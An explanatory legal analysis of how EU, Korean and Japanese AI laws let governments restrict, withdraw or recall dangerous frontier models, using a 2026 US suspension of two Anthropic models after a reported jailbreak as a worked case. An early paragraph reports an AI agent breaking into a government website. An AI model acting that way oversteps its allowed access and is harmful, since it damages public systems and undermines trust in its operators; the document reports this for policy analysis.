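# Powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous frontier AI model in EU, Korean and Japanese law

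## How frontier models reach users, and which laws govern them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. The term is not a legal category. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models and sell access to them worldwide. If a model proved dangerous, a government might want to block its release, have it switched off, or take it back from people already using it. The European Union, South Korea and Japan have each adopted a general law on AI since 2024. None of these laws is mainly a means of shutting models down, and the powers in them that might be used for that purpose differ considerably in force.

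Australia's government disclosed that OpenAI had notified it in September 2026 that an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into a government website. 김 (2026) reported in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a survey of frontier AI rules for the news site ZDNet Korea, that Australia now plans to make incident reports and independent evaluations compulsory. Such rules help a government learn that a model is dangerous, but whether it can then stop the model is a separate question.

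### Models, systems and where the weights are

Most people use AI models only through systems, such as chatbots or coding assistants, in which a company has combined a model with an interface, instructions, filters and tools. The model itself is the trained network, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models. Thousands of products from otherwise unrelated companies can use the same model.

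EU law makes this distinction in its definitions. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into a variety of downstream systems. A provider is whoever develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, paid or free. A business that builds a product on a model is a "downstream provider", even when the model is its own. OpenAI is therefore the provider of both the model and the chatbot.

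Korea's safety duty applies to AI systems. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, has a definition of "AI System" close to the EU's. Japan's law covers "artificial intelligence-related technology", a phrase broad enough to include models and systems without separating them. The distinction affects what an order could achieve, because an order against one product leaves the model running in all the others, while an order against the model stops every product that uses it.

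Just as much depends on where the weights are when a government decides to act. There are four situations to keep apart.

Before release, the developer tests the trained model. The weights are on the developer's own servers, and perhaps a few outside testers have access. A government that intervenes at this stage has almost nothing to undo, but it also has very little evidence to act on, since hardly anyone outside the company has seen what the model does.

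Users of a hosted model send requests over the internet to servers that the provider controls, and the servers send back answers while the model's weights stay on them. The provider can cut off one customer, one country or everyone, so a hosted model is the easiest kind to stop if the provider cooperates.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The developer can delete the original from its download page, but it cannot control copies that others have already downloaded.

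Finally, a developer may use a model only inside the company, to write code or run experiments. The weights are on the same servers, under the same physical security, as in the period before release, but the model is already doing real work, possibly for months, and may never reach a market.

A model can pass through all four, and most of the steps are reversible. A company can take a hosted model offline or stop using an internal one, but it cannot effectively withdraw weights it has published.

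These situations fit EU law unevenly, because the Act's rules on models start from supply. "Placing on the market" is the first making available of a model in the Union, and "making available" is supply for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. Payment is irrelevant, so a free download can count. It is less clear how the rules apply to a model that nobody outside the company receives. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, exempts such use only where it is the "sole purpose". A developer that runs its finance department on an unreleased model would struggle to fit that use within either wording, but it has not clearly placed the model on the market.

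### Three statutes

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its provisions on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the view of Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the start of enforcement made Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

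The Commission supervises these models itself. The AI Office, which commentary often names as the regulator, is part of the Commission, and the Act defines any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. National market surveillance authorities, which check products in each member state, are involved mainly when the concern is an AI system rather than a model.

South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as "Framework Act") became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, together with its Enforcement Decree, the government regulation that sets out the detailed rules. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is the competent authority. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), which publishes official English versions of Korean statutes, lists an amending law promulgated two days before the Act took effect, so the text has already changed.

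Korea's law is in force, but the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) is limiting its enforcement. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing from a Seoul law firm, describes a grace period of at least one year for investigations, corrective orders and fines. During this period, MSIT will investigate only in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and officials may extend it.

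Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The chapters on a national AI plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters followed on 1 September 2025, the date of full effect according to the entry in the OECD's AI policy database, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilisation of AI-related Technology* (2026).

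The headquarters is a different kind of body from the Commission or MSIT. According to the government's English version of the law, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), it sits under the Cabinet, with the Prime Minister as chair and all other ministers as members. Its listed tasks are to draft and promote the national plan, propose important measures and coordinate, and do not include supervising companies. The Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 in substance addresses businesses, according to One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026). This may change, since the Cabinet's second AI plan, of 14 July 2026, commits the government to continuous review of the system, including the Act.

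According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the EU law excludes AI systems for military and national security purposes, and the Korean law excludes those used solely for national defence or security. A frontier model on general sale is not exempt from either law merely because an army also buys it.

### Which models each law singles out

Two of the three laws identify the most powerful models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers often estimate a training run at six FLOPs per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By that rule, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs.

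That model would fall just inside the EU's top class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on one model. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs.

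Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can contest the classification by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model below the threshold can still be classified as posing systemic risk through evaluation or designation. The Commission can also change the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that month's amendments to the Act.

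Providers in this class must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the facilities that house them from cyberattack.

Korea's Article 32 imposes broadly similar duties. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the minister. But the article covers a much narrower set of systems. A system must meet all three conditions in the Enforcement Decree, which 김 sets out: at least 10^26 FLOPs of cumulative training computation, the use of cutting-edge AI technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The example model above would need about eight times as much computation to meet even the first condition.

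The two thresholds differ in legal effect as well as by a factor of ten. In the EU, training computation is a quick way to reach a conclusion about a model's capability, and the Commission can reach the same conclusion on other grounds. In Korea, a model must meet the computation threshold before Article 32 can apply. Suppose a developer finds a far more efficient training method and uses 8 × 10^24 FLOPs to produce a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The Commission could designate that model, but MSIT could not bring it under Article 32 unless the government first amended the decree. Even a model well above 10^26 is not automatically covered in Korea, because the other two conditions require judgement and a developer could dispute both.

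It is uncertain whether any model meets Korea's test. While the decree was still a draft, the Asia Business Daily reported that its 10^26 figure follows a US national security memorandum. It also reported that no model in the world yet met the figure, though the government expected some to do so soon. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government still believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. This is weak evidence about the models on sale in December, because it predates the releases of the following ten months.

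Jie also repeated the officials' description of Korea's safety duties for frontier AI as a world first, and contrasted their technical threshold with an EU approach centred on particular uses, such as health care and recruitment. This contrast omits the EU's separate rules for models, which also have a technical threshold and had applied for more than five months by then, though without enforcement. Korea also regulates by use. Its "high-impact AI" category covers systems in fields such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and lending, whatever the size of the underlying model.

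Japan's Act has no such class, and none of its provisions depend on computation, capability or risk. Its definition of AI-related technology covers both spam filters and frontier models. The Japanese government therefore does not have to prove that a model belongs to a dangerous category before dealing with its developer, and a developer takes on no extra duties by training a more capable model.

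### Four questions for a stopping power

Each of the three laws provides a measure that a government might use against a dangerous model. In the EU, the Commission can make an Article 93 request, a formal demand that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) can order an operator to suspend or correct a violation. The Japanese government can give guidance and advice. These measures can be compared by asking four questions.

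Some powers depend on a breach of the law and others on the danger a model poses. A developer may do everything the law requires and still have a dangerous model. Where a power depends on a breach, the classes described above are decisive, because a company outside them has no frontier duties to breach.

The authority might be able to block new supply without affecting what users already have, or to halt one product while the model keeps running elsewhere. It might also have no power to order anything and only be able to request action.

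Slow procedure that is tolerable for a hosted model can make a power ineffective against an open-weight one. If a developer announces that it will publish weights on Friday, a power that takes a month to use is of little help, however strong it is otherwise.

A fine deters a developer from refusing to comply only if the fine is large relative to what the model earns. Many frontier developers also have their headquarters, staff and servers outside the EU, Korea and Japan, where regulators from those jurisdictions cannot directly shut the servers down.

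## What restriction, withdrawal, recall and suspension mean for a model

The European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of the EU's main power over models, lets the Commission ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the ...". Korean law instead uses the word "suspend". Withdrawal and recall come from the law on physical goods, in which a manufacturer withdraws a faulty toaster from shops and recalls those already sold. Several of the difficulties below arise because a model is not much like a physical product.

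Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall, but not restriction or suspension. Withdrawal is a measure meant to keep a system that is still "in the supply chain" from reaching the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers (people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for private, non-professional purposes) already have. It is a measure aimed at the system's "return to the provider", or at taking it out of service or disabling it, so a provider can carry out a recall by disabling the system without having it returned.

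The Act does not define restriction. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can follow to meet their duties, gives "adjusting licenses or usage restrictions" as examples of it (reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). In that sense, a provider that restricts a model still supplies it, but on narrower terms.

Unlike the other measures, a suspension is expected to end. It can block only new customers, as a withdrawal does, or cut off access for everyone, as a recall does. Article 93 does not contain the word "suspension", but nothing in it obviously prevents the Commission from asking for a withdrawal with an end date. In Korea, the ministry orders an operator to suspend a violation, so the scope of the order depends on the violation.

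### Definitions written for systems

Article 3 defines "recall of an AI system" and "withdrawal of an AI system", but Article 93 applies the same verbs to a model, which no definition covers. The neighbouring definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available on the market" name both systems and models, so the drafters could have written a definition for models here too. The most likely explanation is an oversight, because the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models and the negotiators added them later. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendments added definitions to Article 3 but left these two unchanged.

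One way to fill the gap is to read "model" wherever the definitions use "system". This works well for withdrawal but badly for recall, which covers only what deployers have received, because a deployer by definition uses a system. A software company that licenses a model to build a product is a downstream provider. Under a literal reading, a recall would therefore exclude the companies that receive the model itself, as well as everyone who runs the model at home for personal use.

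Another reading is that recalling a model means recalling every system built on it. That fits the word "deployers", but the Commission addresses its request to the model's provider, which has no power to recall other companies' products. The provider can achieve much the same result by cutting off those products' access to the model if it hosts the model itself, but not if it has published the weights.

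The definitions cover only systems, so on the widest reading the words in Article 93 keep their ordinary meaning from product law, which is to take back or disable whatever has been released, whoever has it. The Code of Practice gives this reading some support. Its signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" when the risks are unacceptable, and the recitals to that chapter limit it to models. But the Code is voluntary and does not bind courts.

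No court has yet had to choose between these readings. A court would probably avoid any reading that left "recall" in Article 93 without any effect of its own. That favours the widest reading, or the first if "deployers" is read broadly enough to include downstream providers. The uncertainty matters mainly for open-weight rather than hosted models.

### A model on the provider's own servers

If customers can reach a hosted model only through its provider, only the provider has to act. It removes the model from its chatbot and its application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests. It does not have to delete the weights, and it can keep using the model internally.

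Withdrawing a hosted model has almost the same effect as recalling it if every answered request counts as a new act of supply, because existing customers lose access along with new ones. If supply happens only once, when the customer signs up, a withdrawal just stops new registrations, and millions of subscribers can keep using the model until it is also recalled. The EU AI Act's definition of making available, "supply ... for distribution or use", fits both readings.

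The Commission can avoid the problem by asking for both withdrawal and recall in an Article 93 request. It is less clear whether its emergency power covers recall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out enforcement procedure, allows interim measures "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". This wording describes withdrawal and does not mention recall, so a provider could argue that such an order did not affect its current subscribers. The Commission would answer that "including" introduces an example, and that a subscription is a continuing supply anyway. The Commission has the stronger argument, but a provider could still take the dispute to court during an emergency.

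In a US example, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two models that Anthropic had launched days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both for all its customers, and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This was a recall in the AI Act's sense, since Anthropic disabled something that people were already using. It was also a suspension, since the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to Classmethod's *利用再開された「Claude Fable 5」をAmazon Bedrockで検証してみた* (2026), a Japanese engineering company's test of the restored model. The weights had never left servers controlled by Anthropic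 and its partners, so nobody had to rebuild or redistribute anything.

### Cloud resellers and other companies' products

Most frontier models reach customers by more than one route. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock, a service that runs on Amazon's servers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers them inside its coding assistant, Copilot. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models counts APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways of placing a model on the market. A withdrawal that closed only the provider's website would leave most of these routes open.

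The Commission has no obvious way to directly address a cloud company that resells a bare model under the developer's name. Article 93 requests go to providers, and the Act's "distributor" category covers only companies that make an AI system available, so the reseller seems to fit no defined role. The provider would have to get the reseller to act, by contract or persuasion.

In June, Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. About four hours later, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of AWS status messages. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day and kept Anthropic's other models running. Copilot kept working, but its users lost whatever Fable 5 did better than the other models. In products built on Fable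 5, sessions in progress failed and new requests fell back to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026).

This is good evidence that a provider and its resellers can remove a hosted model from the whole chain in an evening. It is weaker evidence of what would happen after an EU request. The American order came from the home government of every company involved and was backed by export-control law, and all the companies cooperated. A reseller asked to cut off European customers because of a request addressed to another company might check its contract first.

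A suspension passes down the chain in the same way, and each company has to reverse it afterwards. A withdrawal without a recall is harder to carry out through resellers, because someone has to decide whether a new user of an existing product counts as new supply. For example, if GitHub already offers the model and signs up another programmer, one more person can use the model even though the provider has gained no new customer.

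None of these measures applies to what the model has already produced. Programs it wrote stay in use, as do any smaller models customers have trained on its answers.

### Stopping part of a model's use

Providers already restrict their models in most of the ways a regulator might want. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, restricted by version and by user. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the version without safety classifiers, available to a small group of customers. A safety classifier is a separate program that inspects requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifiers on Fable 5 also restrict capabilities, because they block some content in cybersecurity and biology. AWS warns developers that Fable 5 refuses "materially" more often than earlier Claude models. The Code of Practice lists similar steps as safety measures, such as limiting API access to vetted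 users and widening it gradually.

Restricting a capability affects ordinary users least, but it is the easiest kind of limit to get round. Anthropic concedes in its statement that perfect resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) is probably not possible for any provider at present. Such a restriction still makes misuse harder. That may be enough if the danger is that thousands of unskilled people could get help with an attack, but it is less reassuring against a few patient experts.

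A restriction on certain users works only if the provider can identify them. The American order left US citizens free to use both models but covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explained that Anthropic turned the models off for everybody because it was difficult to restrict use by nationality alone. An account may show a billing address and an employer, but usually not the user's nationality. If a regulator bases a restriction on information the provider doesn't have, the provider will either shut the model down for everybody or leave the restriction unenforced.

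Restriction by country is simpler, and an EU measure would usually take this form because the Commission's power concerns the Union market. The provider blocks European accounts and internet addresses. Some Europeans will get round the block by routing their traffic through another country. A consultancy in Zurich could also get round it legally by running the model and sending the results to a client in Milan. The Act applies to companies abroad when people in the Union use their systems' output, but a measure that stops supply on the Union market would not by itself stop the consultancy from doing this.

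Restricting customers to older or more heavily guarded versions is often the most practical option. Customers still have something to use, and the provider can check compliance by looking at which model responds to requests. This option makes sense only if the danger lies in the newest version.

### The cost to other businesses

The companies that lose most when a model is suspended may have done nothing wrong and may have no part in the procedure. After the June shutdown, more than a hundred technology and security executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the US government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes their complaint that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Security teams had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The signatories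 also claimed that there was no real risk, which should be treated with some caution because they wanted their tools back. Their point about defenders does not depend on that claim, since the ability to find software flaws makes a model both useful and dangerous.

These burdens affect whether a measure is lawful. EU law requires public authorities to act proportionately, which means a measure must suit its purpose and go no further than that purpose requires. Article 93 sets a similar test by allowing the Commission to request measures only "where necessary and appropriate". A provider resisting a full withdrawal would argue that hospitals and banks depend on the model and that a classifier would be enough.

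Wide use is also a reason to restrict a model, because a model built into thousands of products can spread harm through all of them. This is part of what the Act means by systemic risk. A regulator should judge the loss to users by comparing the model with their next best option. Copilot's users went back to Opus 4.8, so they lost the difference between two strong models and faced the disruption of an unannounced change. A company whose product worked only with Fable 5 lost far more. Where the danger allows, a regulator could reduce the harm to customers by giving them a few weeks' notice to move.

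The June case also shows how hard it is to judge at the time whether a measure is necessary. Anthropic argued that the reported jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. But The State of AI reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or take the model down, and the chief executive declined. Before access resumed, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, according to Classmethod. In hindsight, the classifier was a narrower measure than the shutdown, but Anthropic needed part of those three weeks to build it, and without the shutdown the model would have stayed on sale and vulnerable to the jailbreak during that time.

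### Open weights that people have already copied

Publishing the weights limits what each act can achieve. A restriction through new licence terms binds only those who download the model under them. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable by their terms, so earlier users keep their rights. A suspension achieves even less, since taking the download page down for three weeks leaves existing copies running and gives people a reason to download one elsewhere.

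Recalling open weights involves three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty: stopping further downloads, stopping commercial hosting and reaching private copies. The common claim that recall is impossible does not distinguish between them.

A provider withdraws a model to stop further downloads, by deleting the files from its own page and from the public repositories where it posted them. A willing provider can do this in an afternoon. It does not control copies that other people have re-uploaded, many of which will be altered. The Commission accepts that not every modification creates a new model, so some altered copies would still be the original provider's model. Others would have a new provider, whom the Commission would have to approach separately.

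Commercial hosts are companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. An authority can find them because they have names, addresses and paying customers, but stopping them is legally difficult. Anthropic could ask AWS to revoke access because the two companies have a contract. A developer that has given its model away under a permissive licence may have no contract with the hosts and no means of making them stop. An Article 93 request to that developer would not bind the hosts. If a host sells a chatbot or another finished system, the national authorities that supervise products may have powers over it.

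Only private copies are out of reach, because nobody has a list of them and a file of weights has no connection back to its maker. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, lists a November post about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model, on his laptop. At four bits per parameter, its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. One of the largest models, with a trillion parameters, would take up 500 gigabytes at the same precision and need several data-centre chips to run at a useful speed. Many people could store such a model, but far fewer could run it without renting machines.

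Getting every copy of the model back is impossible, but the Act defines recall to include any measure "aiming to" take a system out of service. A provider that took down the files, wrote to its known business users, asked the hosts to stop and offered a safer replacement would have carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies went on running. On the literal reading of "deployers", it would not even have to try to reach private users. A provider can therefore fulfil the duty without making the model safe, since the people who wanted the dangerous capability are the least likely to heed a recall notice.

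Signatories to the Code of Practice must protect a model's weights from theft "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". Publication and deletion both end this duty because neither leaves any secret weights to protect.

Industry has used this difficulty to argue against the power itself. In *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association of computer and internet companies, disputed the legal basis of the draft rule on interim measures. It also warned that such measures could disrupt many of the products built on a model and might prove "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". After the June shutdown, the Chinese developer MiniMax made the same difficulty a selling point, advertising its open-weight M3 as a model that nobody can switch off centrally, according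 to The State of AI.

The Commission kept the power in the final regulation, and there is a good case for that decision. The burden on downstream applications is a reason to use the power sparingly. The June shutdown, two months after the association wrote, showed that hosted models can be taken offline. With open weights, the objection holds for private copies, which are out of reach, but the regulation's example is preventing a model from being made available, and a provider can close its own downloads. Doing so may matter most in the first days after publication, before copies have spread. If providers could escape the power by publishing their weights, they would also have an incentive to choose the one kind of release that nobody can undo.

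Despite that reply, the association still has a point, because a workable measure can do very little good. If harm grows with the number of users, as with automated fraud, ending downloads and persuading the large hosts to stop would remove much of it. But a withdrawal after publication comes too late if one competent group could do the damage with a single copy, for instance by breaking into the controls of a power grid.

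## The European Commission's power to request measures

Articles 90 to 93 of the AI Act set out how the European Commission can find out about a dangerous model and what it can then ask the provider to do. Article 101 lets it fine the provider. Campaigners call these powers an escalation ladder, which is fair, although the Commission can skip several steps.

### Alerts, questions and tests

An alert from the EU's scientific panel can start the process. The panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office on systemic risks and other matters, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert has to name a contact at the provider and give the facts and reasons.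 According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules, it needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes on a full panel.

After an alert from the panel, the Commission can use its investigative powers once it has informed the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states. The panel can choose whether to send an alert, and the Commission can decline to act on one or start an inquiry without one.

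The usual next step is a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission ask for the documentation that a provider must draw up anyway, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" the information, so answering is compulsory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the scientific panel's members can also ask the Commission to send a request, but the Commission may decline.

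Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly rather than rely on the provider's documents. To check the provider's compliance, it must first have gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. To investigate systemic risks from a model classified as posing them, it can begin an evaluation without that step. In both cases it must consult the AI Board beforehand, but the article does not require it to follow the Board's advice.

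The procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it runs. They can have every level of access that the provider's own employees have. A tester who only has the public chatbot sees the model with its filters on, which may hide a dangerous capability. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they run. The regulation leaves the deadline for access to be set in each decision, and it does not limit how long an evaluation may take.

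The AI Office may, but does not have to, hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access or measures.

### Three kinds of measure

Everything the Commission requests under Article 93 must be "necessary and appropriate". Within that limit, the article has three points.

Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which require every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it. Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the additional duties for models with systemic risk. A provider that meets the duties in Articles 53 and 54 but keeps the weights of a model with systemic risk on a badly protected server has broken Article 55, but the Commission could not use point (a)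 to make it secure the server. The Commission would have to fine the provider for the breach or rely on one of the other two points.

Point (b) covers measures to reduce a risk, such as a stronger safety classifier or tighter checks on users. The Commission can request them only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk across the EU. Concern is less than proof, so the Commission does not have to show that harm has happened or is likely. "Substantiated" presumably means that the Commission needs evidence, not just a suspicion. The concern must also come from the Commission's own evaluation, so a newspaper investigation, a provider's incident report or another government's test results might justify starting an evaluation but cannot replace one.

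Point (c) lets the Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These market measures are the most drastic in the article, but point (c) sets no condition of its own for requesting them.

### Whether a market measure needs an evaluation first

On one reading, point (c) stands alone, and the Commission can request a withdrawal whenever it can show that one is necessary and appropriate. The wording favours this reading, because the drafters put the evaluation requirement in point (b) when they could easily have put it in point (c) or in the opening words that govern all three points. Only semicolons separate the points in the European Commission's official text, but nothing suggests that the conditions in an earlier point also apply to a later one.

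A practical argument also supports this reading. An evaluation needs the provider's cooperation. If the Commission could not request a withdrawal without an evaluation, a provider could hold off the request by refusing access to the model and accepting a fine, and the providers with the most to hide would have the most reason to do so.

On the other reading, a market measure is a stronger form of the measures in points (a) and (b), so it depends on a breach of Articles 53 and 54 or on an evaluation that has raised serious concern. It would be odd if the Commission needed an evaluation to request a better filter but not to request the model's withdrawal from the market. Recital 164, as reproduced with Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, gives this reading some support. It lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to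 enforce "compliance with the obligations", which suggests a remedy for a breach rather than a free-standing power over dangerous products. A provider could also argue that, under EU law, any serious interference with a business should have a clear legal basis.

Neither reading is fully convincing. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot add a condition that the article lacks, and Recital 164 does not mention an evaluation as a precondition for market measures. But a measure must be "necessary" for a legitimate purpose, so the Commission could not, for example, request a withdrawal to help a European competitor. Most plausibly, the Commission must link a market measure to a breach of the provider's obligations or to a systemic risk, and must have evidence of that link, but the evidence need not come from an Article 92 evaluation. No court has ruled on this.

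Whether market measures can respond to risk or only enforce obligations matters less for models with systemic risk, because Article 55 obliges their providers to assess and reduce those risks. A provider that knows its model can do large-scale harm and leaves it on the market unchanged is probably in breach, so the Commission could justify a measure on either reading. The difference matters when a provider has done everything that could reasonably be asked and the model is still dangerous. The Commission could then act if measures can respond to risk, but would struggle to justify one if they only enforce obligations.

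Requiring an evaluation first would also slow the Commission down. If criminals discovered that a hosted model would plan attacks on hospital networks, and the AI Office had never tested that model, the Commission would have to consult the Board, demand access, run its tests and write up its concern before it could request a withdrawal. Without that requirement, it could base its request on the attacks.

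### Whether a request binds

In ordinary language, a company can refuse a request. Elsewhere, the AI Act allows national authorities to *require* a company to withdraw an AI system, so the choice of "request" in Article 93 looks deliberate. Under Article 93, the Commission makes a provider's commitments binding "by decision", the EU's standard form for an act that binds one particular company. The article does not use those words for requests. The Commission's own usage does not clarify what "request" means. Its online answer to a common question, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, refers to "requiring" risk mitigation but "requesting" a restriction, withdrawal or recall, although Article 93 uses the same verb for all of them.

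Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails "to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An Article 93 request is in effect binding, because refusing one is an offence in itself. The Commission would not have to prove that the provider had broken any other duty. A lawful request can therefore require a provider that has so far complied with the whole Act to take its model off the market, which makes the power broader than an order to end a violation.

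The July regulation also weakens the argument from the word "request". It refers to a Commission "decision requesting access" to a model for an evaluation, so the Commission evidently thinks that a request can take the form of a binding decision. The Commission could draft an Article 93 request in the same way. A provider that wanted to challenge such a request before being fined might have to accept that it was binding, because the EU courts can annul only acts that have binding legal effects.

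But the Commission cannot carry out the measure itself, and Article 101 gives it no obvious way to increase the pressure on a company day by day. Many EU laws provide for periodic penalty payments, which add up for each day that a company disobeys. Article 101 mentions such payments in its sentence on how to set the amount, and the July regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but the paragraph that grants the power to impose penalties covers only fines. The references appear to be left over from another text. A court would be unlikely to let the Commission impose a type of penalty that the Act mentions but does not authorise. The Commission can consider the duration of a refusal when it sets the fine, and perhaps open a second case if the refusal continues, but either route is slower than a daily penalty.

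### Commitments and the right to be heard

Many cases may never reach a formal request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during a structured dialogue, to take measures against that risk, the Commission may adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. This gives the provider certainty and some influence over the wording, while the Commission gets a result without having to prove anything. For a model that helps with cyberattacks, the provider might commit to offering the most capable version only to vetted security teams, which would in effect restrict the model's availability.

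The Commission can issue a decision making a company's commitments binding only if the company offered them in the structured dialogue. Commitments made in the AI Office's informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain voluntary.

It is less clear what happens if a provider breaks a binding commitment. EU competition law has a similar procedure and expressly allows the Commission to fine a company for doing so, but Article 101 of the AI Act has no such ground. The provider offers the commitment, so breaking it does not fit easily under failure to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested". The July regulation allows the Commission to reopen a closed case when a provider breaks its commitments, and the Commission could then fine the provider for the original infringement, if there was one. The Commission could also argue that ignoring a binding decision infringes the Act. That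 seems reasonable, but a company facing a fine of several hundred million euros would contest it.

A provider that wants to contest a measure has procedural rights under Article 94, which applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, a law written for ordinary products. The authority must state the exact grounds for the measure, tell the provider how to appeal, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the authority may act first and hear the provider afterwards.

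The provider has additional rights when the Commission moves towards a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then see the documents the case relies on, with business secrets removed, while its outside lawyers and experts can usually see nearly everything. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

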